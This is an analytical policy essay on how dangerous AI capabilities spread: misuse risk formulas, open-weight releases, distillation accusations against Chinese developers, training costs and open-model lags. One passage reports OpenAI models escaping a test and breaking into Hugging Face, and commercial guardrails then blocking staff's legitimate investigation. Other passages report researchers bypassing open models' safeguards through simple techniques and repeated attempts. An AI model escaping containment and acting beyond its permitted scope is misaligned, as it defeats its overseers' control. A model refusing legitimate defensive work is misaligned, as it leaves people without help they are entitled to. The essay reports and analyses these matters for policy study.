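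The formula is the same as for misuse, except that p is now the chance that one member wrongly thinks the step worthwhile. If the step's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% with four members and 97% with 20.

In the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, people thought only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. An AI developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model makes a similar choice on behalf of every other developer. The number of developers matters more here than the number of holders of the capability, because any one developer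 can publish.

The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position act less readily than their own judgement suggests. They might hold a vote, or act only if the benefit looks large. In one version of the model, members of a group of two should act only if their estimate of the value is above 0.54, and members of a group of four only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that much progress has come from mavericks and whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

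The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, but in a vote among AI developers, a company that sells access to a closed AI system would gain from a decision against open weights.

### Unequal holders and better defences

The misuse formula assigns every holder the same probability of misuse, p, but the risk can depend more on who the holders are than on their number. If 99 holders each have a 0.1% chance of misusing a model and one has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is about 28%, compared with about 9% without the riskiest holder. The first holders are usually large companies with a lot to lose, whereas an open release adds anyone with suitable hardware, so the average p may rise along with n.

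For most new holders, though, p is probably close to zero. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

The holders' chances of attacking are also not independent, because they all depend on how useful AI turns out to be for mass killing. It may be useless, making no holder dangerous, or very useful, making many dangerous. Suppose that p, each holder's chance of attacking, is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the risk of at least one attack among 100 holders falls from 63% to 43%, and it can never exceed 50% however many holders there are. The expected number of attacks is unchanged, so if one occurs, others are more likely to follow. Bostrom also expects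 that after one such attack, more people would think of carrying out another.

Counting holders also leaves out customers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used two commercial models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. A supplier can cut off a customer like this only if it notices the misuse, and it can't cut off a holder at all.

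The most important thing the formula leaves out is that defenders gain the capability too. If defences stop some of the attempts, p falls. To keep the risk from 100 holders as low as the risk from three, defences would have to stop 97% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

Cybersecurity offers some hope. Kapoor and Narayanan note that anyone can download automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools, had better access to their own systems and became more secure as a result. But the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

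Finding software flaws is now much easier than fixing them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 of these, but only 75 flaws had been patched, and several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. On average, attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw in less than a day. For flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 days to 43.

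Some defenders may also lack good models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) warns that open-source developers and maintainers of critical infrastructure systems are short of resources and may not have access to the best AI. If so, attackers and defenders could hold equal capability on average while a small water company had none.

### What users gain from rival developers

Users have good reason to want more than one developer because competition lowers prices, as the debugging example showed. Aspen Digital cites tests in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did well against leading American models on cybersecurity tasks for half the cost.

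Rivals also make it harder for one owner to dictate terms. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic told users when this happened unless it suspected them of distillation. Researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. Rivalry may not have been the reason, but customers have less leverage when they can't go elsewhere.

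The day after the apology, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its unrestricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic found the rule so complex to follow that it withdrew both models from everyone until the government lifted the ban on 30 June. Customers with a second supplier could keep working.

If each supplier is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, a customer with one supplier has no access 5% of the time, a customer with two 0.25% of the time, and a customer with three about 0.01% of the time. The second supplier provides nearly all the benefit of having backups, while the risk of misuse rises with each new holder of the capability. On these figures, the best arrangement would be a few competing developers that do not release their model weights.

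But suppliers can all fail at once. A foreign customer that can choose among three American companies, for example, has little protection if the US government restricts them all. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that even countries that side with a superpower have no guarantee of getting its best models in a crisis.

Companies can also refuse the same request for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial models, safety guardrails blocked their requests. Aspen Digital reports that the staff turned to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face could continue only because it held a model itself, since having several suppliers had not been enough.

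### Limiting the holders or preparing for them

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to limit how many actors hold the capability. They propose that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, that developers protect their models' weights from theft, and that public models have safeguards against misuse. They also call for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

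They want to keep the capability from terrorists, not rival states. They think it implausible that companies could keep their weights from a superpower's spies, and trying to would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American AI depends. But the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and neither the United States nor China would benefit if terrorists could make a plague.

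Toner accepts most of this account of the danger, including that one attack could kill millions, but objects that restriction can't last when a given capability keeps getting cheaper. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. Infrastructure operators could improve their security, and governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and pay for broader vaccines.

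Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by letting the work start sooner. Developers could also lengthen it by delaying open releases, which Toner supports. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

Others object to restriction because it concentrates power. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to enforce it, a government would have to control which models companies could publish and who could rent them, and that its demands would grow as the technology advanced. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The Stimson Center adds that officials can use safety rules to punish companies they dislike.

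The Stimson Center, like Kapoor and Narayanan, prefers resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks wherever they come from. But it says a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that resilience requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, which they think the US government does badly.

Supporters of restriction can reply that some defences take longer to build than any buffer is likely to last. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that infrastructure software can go unpatched for years and that many viruses still have no cure. An article in Lawfare points out that attackers can remove safeguards from open models after release. Against restriction, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible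 as the number of developers grows. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat a policy of restriction, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

The misuse formula suggests that delay and preparation are worth much more together than separately. Suppose that a capability is about to spread from three holders to 100, each with a 1% chance of misusing it in any year. A delay would keep the number at three for one more year. Preparation takes a year to complete and then stops 97% of attempts. These are the chances of at least one successful attack within five years:

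| | No preparation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 99% | 68% |
| One-year delay | 98% | 14% |

A delay is almost worthless if nobody uses it to prepare, and preparing without one leaves a dangerous first year. Toner's combination of short delays and urgent work does best, provided that defences can stop nearly every attempt.

It is easier to imagine defenders keeping up with attackers in software than in disease, because a model that finds a flaw can help to fix it, while a pathogen may spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. Few ordinary users would miss a model's expertise in virology if it were withheld. The case for keeping weights private is therefore much stronger for a model that can design a pathogen than for one that is only good at finding bugs.

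## What it costs to repeat a first build

Governments can keep a capability among a few holders only while newcomers can't afford to reproduce it. For newcomers, building a frontier model is getting more expensive, while matching last year's best model is getting cheaper. People will expect a handful of developers if they consider only the rising cost, or hundreds if they consider only the falling one.

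### Dearer at the frontier, cheaper behind it

Developers have increased training compute for frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in performance per dollar implies that training costs rise about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5-fold.

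Matching an existing model also gets cheaper as chip prices fall and as better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, and gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Other estimates are spread across much of that range. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the price of running models and found that the cost of a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. After they removed the effects of competition and cheaper chips, about threefold remained for better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each score with the least training compute so far. (MIRI is a research institute concerned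 with the dangers of advanced AI.)

The next table assumes that a frontier training run costs $500 million today and that the cost of new frontier runs grows 3.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure. The cost of repeating today's capability falls each year by a factor of 1.49 because of better chips, and by a further factor of two, three or ten because of better software.

| Years from now | New frontier run | Today's capability, software gain of 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
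|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $1.75 billion | $168 million | $112 million | $34 million |
| 2 | $6.1 billion | $56 million | $25 million | $2.3 million |
| 3 | $21 billion | $19 million | $5.6 million | $150,000 |

Even with the slowest software progress, repeating today's capability three years from now would cost less than a thousandth as much as a frontier training run at that time. If software progress were tenfold a year, a small business could afford it.

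The $150,000 is probably too low. Ho points out that a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, although the two designs aren't very different. To explain this, he suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, including text that stronger models wrote, and that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment he cites, replacing an older network design with the Transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run 30 times larger.

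Both explanations imply difficulties for a newcomer with a small budget. The newcomer trains at a scale where the savings are smaller, and some of the data it needs exists only because someone else has built a stronger model.

### What the final run leaves out

The $500 million in the example pays for one final training run. Before that run, a developer tests many ideas on smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, reports that experiments take up most of AI labs' compute spending.

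Suppose the first developer spends $1.5 billion on experiments and $500 million on its final run. A follower that already knows which approach works might spend the same amount on its final run but need only a third of the experiments. It would then spend $1 billion in total, half as much as the first developer. A comparison of the final runs alone would miss this saving.

Followers still have to run their own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A developer may know that a method works elsewhere, but it still has to learn how to make the method work on its own chips and data.

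DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the best-known figure for a cheap build, has the same problem. It covered the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek later made its reasoning model R1, but left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2026, three US agencies said it also left out the cost of data obtained through "malicious distillation", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

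A developer that wants to stay at the frontier must spend far more. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Part of that went to serving customers, but a rival would also need customers to fund its next model.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

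In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho examines whether a developer that far behind could make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently. It could invent better methods than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. An algorithm that makes everyone's compute twice as productive leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

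**Inventing better methods.** Ho concludes that invention, if anything, favours richer labs, although a shortage of compute also encourages it. DeepSeek has devised several techniques that save compute, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and richer labs can pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed most of the major innovations, including reasoning models. Invention matters for anyone hoping to take the lead, because copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up.

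**Copying methods.** The best example of copying is the reproduction of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew the outline of the design but not the details had nearly reproduced it. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and by Ho's estimate took about half as much compute to train (1.4 × 10²¹ operations against 3 × 10²¹).

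Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took relatively little compute. If the o1 figure is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, R1 needed between a third and a thirtieth of o1's compute.

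Ho attributes part of this speed to a "four minute mile" effect, in which labs become willing to put serious effort into something once another lab has shown it is possible. He has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, one of the fastest labs to copy the work already had plenty of compute.

A follower that understood a new method the day it came out would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Leaders also copy, most easily when the poorer lab publishes its weights and methods. In one economic study that Ho cites, a 10% rise in other firms' research on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. That is a real benefit, but it hardly suggests that copying can replace 90% of a developer's compute.

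**Training on a rival's outputs.** Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, helps followers more than leaders because the leader already has the stronger model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family to test how much capability it could pass on. The second column below gives active parameters, the number of weights a model uses to process each token.

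| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, but did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Guessing on GPQA Diamond would score 25%. The smallest model scored only about nine points above that, while R1 scored more than 46 points above it. Testing only on MATH would make the smallest model look like a nearly complete copy of R1.

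The data requirement was only about 4 billion tokens. Broader evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's small models suggest something similar. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

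Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. With a fourfold saving, for example, the follower would still need two and a half times the compute it has. It would also need its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because imitation alone is unlikely to produce good reasoning across many kinds of work. The leader could also stop selling access to its best model, which would leave the follower with nothing to distil.

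### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through services that resell access. It said it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

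In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. Anthropic described nearly 29 million exchanges in a letter to US senators, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, its count for an overlapping period had grown to more than 151 million, according to ThePrint.

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without knowing their length. Ho uses a suggestion of 10,000 tokens each, which gives these rough totals:

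| Accused developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, April–June 2026 | nearly 29 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

If these counts are right, MiniMax and Alibaba collected far more than the 4 billion tokens used to distil R1. DeepSeek collected less, so Claude's outputs alone can't explain much of its progress. However, Anthropic says DeepSeek concentrated on especially useful material, such as step-by-step reasoning.

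On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named the four companies above, along with StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The agencies accused DeepSeek of distilling models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. They said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

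The Next Web reports that none of the six answered requests for comment on the advisory, and that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI. According to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*, the embassy had denied earlier accusations too, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The fullest rebuttal came from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

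Developers do routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Tian's reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, though, because it competes with these companies and supports controls on exporting chips to China.

Evidence that distillation took place doesn't show that it explains China's progress. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found strong evidence of the practice but thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up, since they also innovate themselves. She testified in April, before the larger allegations, but the later disclosures still don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.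 Toner's view therefore seems safer than the agencies' description of distillation as "core", at least for DeepSeek.

Theft of the weights would be much worse for the victim than distillation, which can't copy a whole model, as Toner explains. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. A thief would avoid almost all the cost of repeating the build and pay only to run the model.

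### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. If followers mainly lack compute, these controls should delay Chinese developers in building a frontier system. Epoch AI found in January 2025 that the training compute of leading Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere.

Chinese developers also have less money for chips. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make from AI. One of China's large sites, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

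But 7% of the largest data centre is still an enormous amount of compute. Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Horinger is equivalent to about 105,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run used a third of that capacity, the two sites would need the following times:

| Training run | Operations | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
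| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 32 hours | 2 hours |
| o1, speculative estimate | 4 × 10²⁵ | 13 days | 1 day |
| Grok 4, speculative estimate (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165 days | 12 days |

Splitting a training run across so many chips would be less efficient in practice, and these times exclude experiments. Still, no plausible restriction on new chips would now stop a well-funded Chinese developer from repeating R1. Export controls are much more effective at slowing training runs on the scale of Grok 4 or larger, and at limiting how many copies of a finished model a developer can run.

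Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. If Chinese models are good partly because they learned from American ones, their quality doesn't show that the controls have failed, and large-scale distillation also takes chips. That is reasonable, but it also means the controls are less effective while American companies sell access to their best models. Ho thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap depends on smuggling, cloud rental and China's own chip production.

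### How far behind the next developer is

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap looked smaller in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, which placed it between two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. On a different index that gives more weight to programming and agent tasks, K3 was less than two months behind.

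These figures compare Kimi K3 with American models it had already matched. To estimate when the next developer will repeat the latest build, we need to know how long followers will take to reach the current frontier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had an estimated ECI score of 161. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and expected the two developers to reach that score 8.6 to 8.8 months after the announcement, with a range of about 6.5 to 12.5 months.

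OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If Moonshot continued to gain about 14 points a year from Kimi K3's score, it would reach 166 in April 2027, about seven months after Astra. The long-run average may therefore be a better guide to the lag than the four or five months implied by Kimi K3's score. In cybersecurity, where capability is most sensitive, the best open-weight model was also six to seven months behind the best closed ones in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

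All these lags are measured between release dates, so they can misstate the time between builds. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If the leader tests its models for months and the follower releases its own right after training, the follower is further behind than the release dates suggest.

### Counting the developers

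The lag measures only the distance to the leading Chinese developer. To see how many developers repeat a capability, we can pick a score and count the companies that reach it. This is the result for three ECI scores, using models in Epoch AI's data released by the end of 2025:

| ECI score | OpenAI reached it by | Others that reached it by the end of 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | January 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | 7 |
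| 145 | April 2025 | Google, xAI, Alibaba, Anthropic, Moonshot | 6 |
| 150 | August 2025 | Google | 2 |

Six developers passed a score of 145 in less than seven months. Google was second, about seven weeks after OpenAI released o3, although OpenAI had announced it the previous December. Google took a little over three months to match the higher score of 150.

The totals are sensitive to the cut-off. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 missed 150 by 0.07 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 145 by 0.4, both much less than the margin of error. The total at 150 also did not stay at two for long, since Anthropic and Moonshot had both passed that score comfortably by the following summer.

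More developers reach a fixed compute threshold over time, but the number near the frontier may not grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would rise from about ten in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. But it expected only 11 models in 2030 to be trained with more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, or as few as three in its conservative scenario. The number of companies would be lower, since one developer may release several models.

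### Would they have built it anyway?

Six developers that reach the same score may not have done so independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made more than once. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases. Most had two discoverers, but two of the cases had nine.

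Merton argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people are likely to make a discovery, so losing any one of them only delays it. AI developers also share many inputs, including published research, web text and chips from the same few suppliers. If Merton's pattern holds for AI, stopping one company from completing the first build would mostly change who completed it.

Merton noted that scientists often abandon a line of work when they learn that someone else has finished it, so many discoveries that seem unique would otherwise have been repeated. But an AI company that loses the race to a new capability can still sell its own version, and it now knows that the capability can be built. We should therefore expect more repetition in AI than in science, but a smaller share of it will be independent in Merton's sense, because the followers know what the leader has achieved.

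The definition of independent development used here is looser, since it lets a developer learn from a rival's ideas but not from its weights or model outputs. Of the six developers that passed 145, the US agencies accuse two, Alibaba and Moonshot, of distillation. They date Alibaba's alleged campaign to late 2025, after its qualifying model came out in July, and the start of Moonshot's to mid-2025, before its model came out in November. If those dates are complete, five of the six qualify as independent, or four if Alibaba had also been distilling earlier.

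Google provides the clearest evidence that the capability did not depend on one company. In March 2025, before anyone could buy access to o3, Google released a model that scored 144, which was within the margin of error of o3's score.

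## How open weights change the number of holders

When Google matched o3 in 2025, it became the only new holder of that capability, because it keeps its weights private. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and from that day anyone with enough hardware could become a holder without developing a model and without Moonshot knowing.

### What a developer gives up

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers, repair safeguards that someone has bypassed and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute. Holders can pass on copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

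Once a model's weights are open, the only safeguards sure to remain are those the developer trained into them, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A holder can often train that tendency out again, but may not need to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to build exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of its successor in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They published the work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had a similar experience with another developer's model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.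 When it refused a task, AISI could get it to comply with a few more attempts.

A developer can also try to weaken the dangerous skill itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model was still strong at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model did as well as Anthropic's restricted June model at attacking three simulated networks and refused none of the tasks.

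Nobody can take back open weights once they are published, which is why users value them and governments worry about them. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to a supplier, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June could not have removed GLM-5.2, published the same month, from the machines that already had it.

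Most people who use open models probably never become holders, because they rent the model from a hosting company. One of these, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. If one host cuts off a customer, the customer can go to another host with the same weights.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is an early test of what happens when anyone can run a model that is good at hacking. More than a month after its weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, saw little public sign that much had changed. A run of critical software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", then followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view that an open release speeds up existing trouble without creating a new kind of disaster,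 but admits to being nervous about it. The October disclosures don't settle the question, because they are flaws that somebody found and reported, often in order to fix them, and closed models find flaws too.

### Looking back and looking forward

How long a capability stays with a few holders depends on how soon some developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so open models as a group were 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day, then drops when someone publishes a better open model, so an average over all days is longer than an average over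 release days.

The forward lag is the time an open model takes to match a given closed model. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody can know the forward lag for Fable 5.2 until an open model reaches 368.

The two methods give different answers when progress is uneven. Suppose closed models score 100 in January, 110 in April and, after a breakthrough, 130 in May. An open model reaches 110 in August. Looking back from August, the lag is four months. If open models then gain five points a month, they reach 130 in December, so the lag looking forward from May is seven months. We can't estimate the forward lag by averaging the gaps that have already closed, because the longest ones may not have closed yet.

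In July, AISI looked back from the best open models and found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. It warned that this lag could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Its December result partly answered that question. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5, so in this case the lag was within the range AISI had estimated.

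Predicting the lag by extending a trend line is riskier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task that a model can finish half the time. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend on one popular index and got a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. But Dborin also gave a reason to doubt that forecast, which is that the lag averaged over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December was 93 days.

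### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, it takes the best open model so far and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in test scores, it recalculates them from many random resamples of the results and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. This threshold is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher.

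Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months between 2023 and October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch AI index to measure the lag in hacking alone. The table lists these results alongside AISI's and those from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private.

| What the tests measure | Period or date | Lag of open models, in months |
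|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Hacking (AISI) | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Various abilities, public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Various abilities, private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 |

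If a benchmark's questions are on the web, a developer can deliberately or accidentally train a model on them, or on thousands of similar tasks. This is called contamination, and it may explain much of the difference between the last two rows. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language.

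| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

Contamination is one of several problems with these tests. When every model scores above 90%, a test barely distinguishes between them, whether or not anyone has seen the questions. Scores can also be too low. Private testers often rent open models from outside hosts so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host makes the model look worse than it is.

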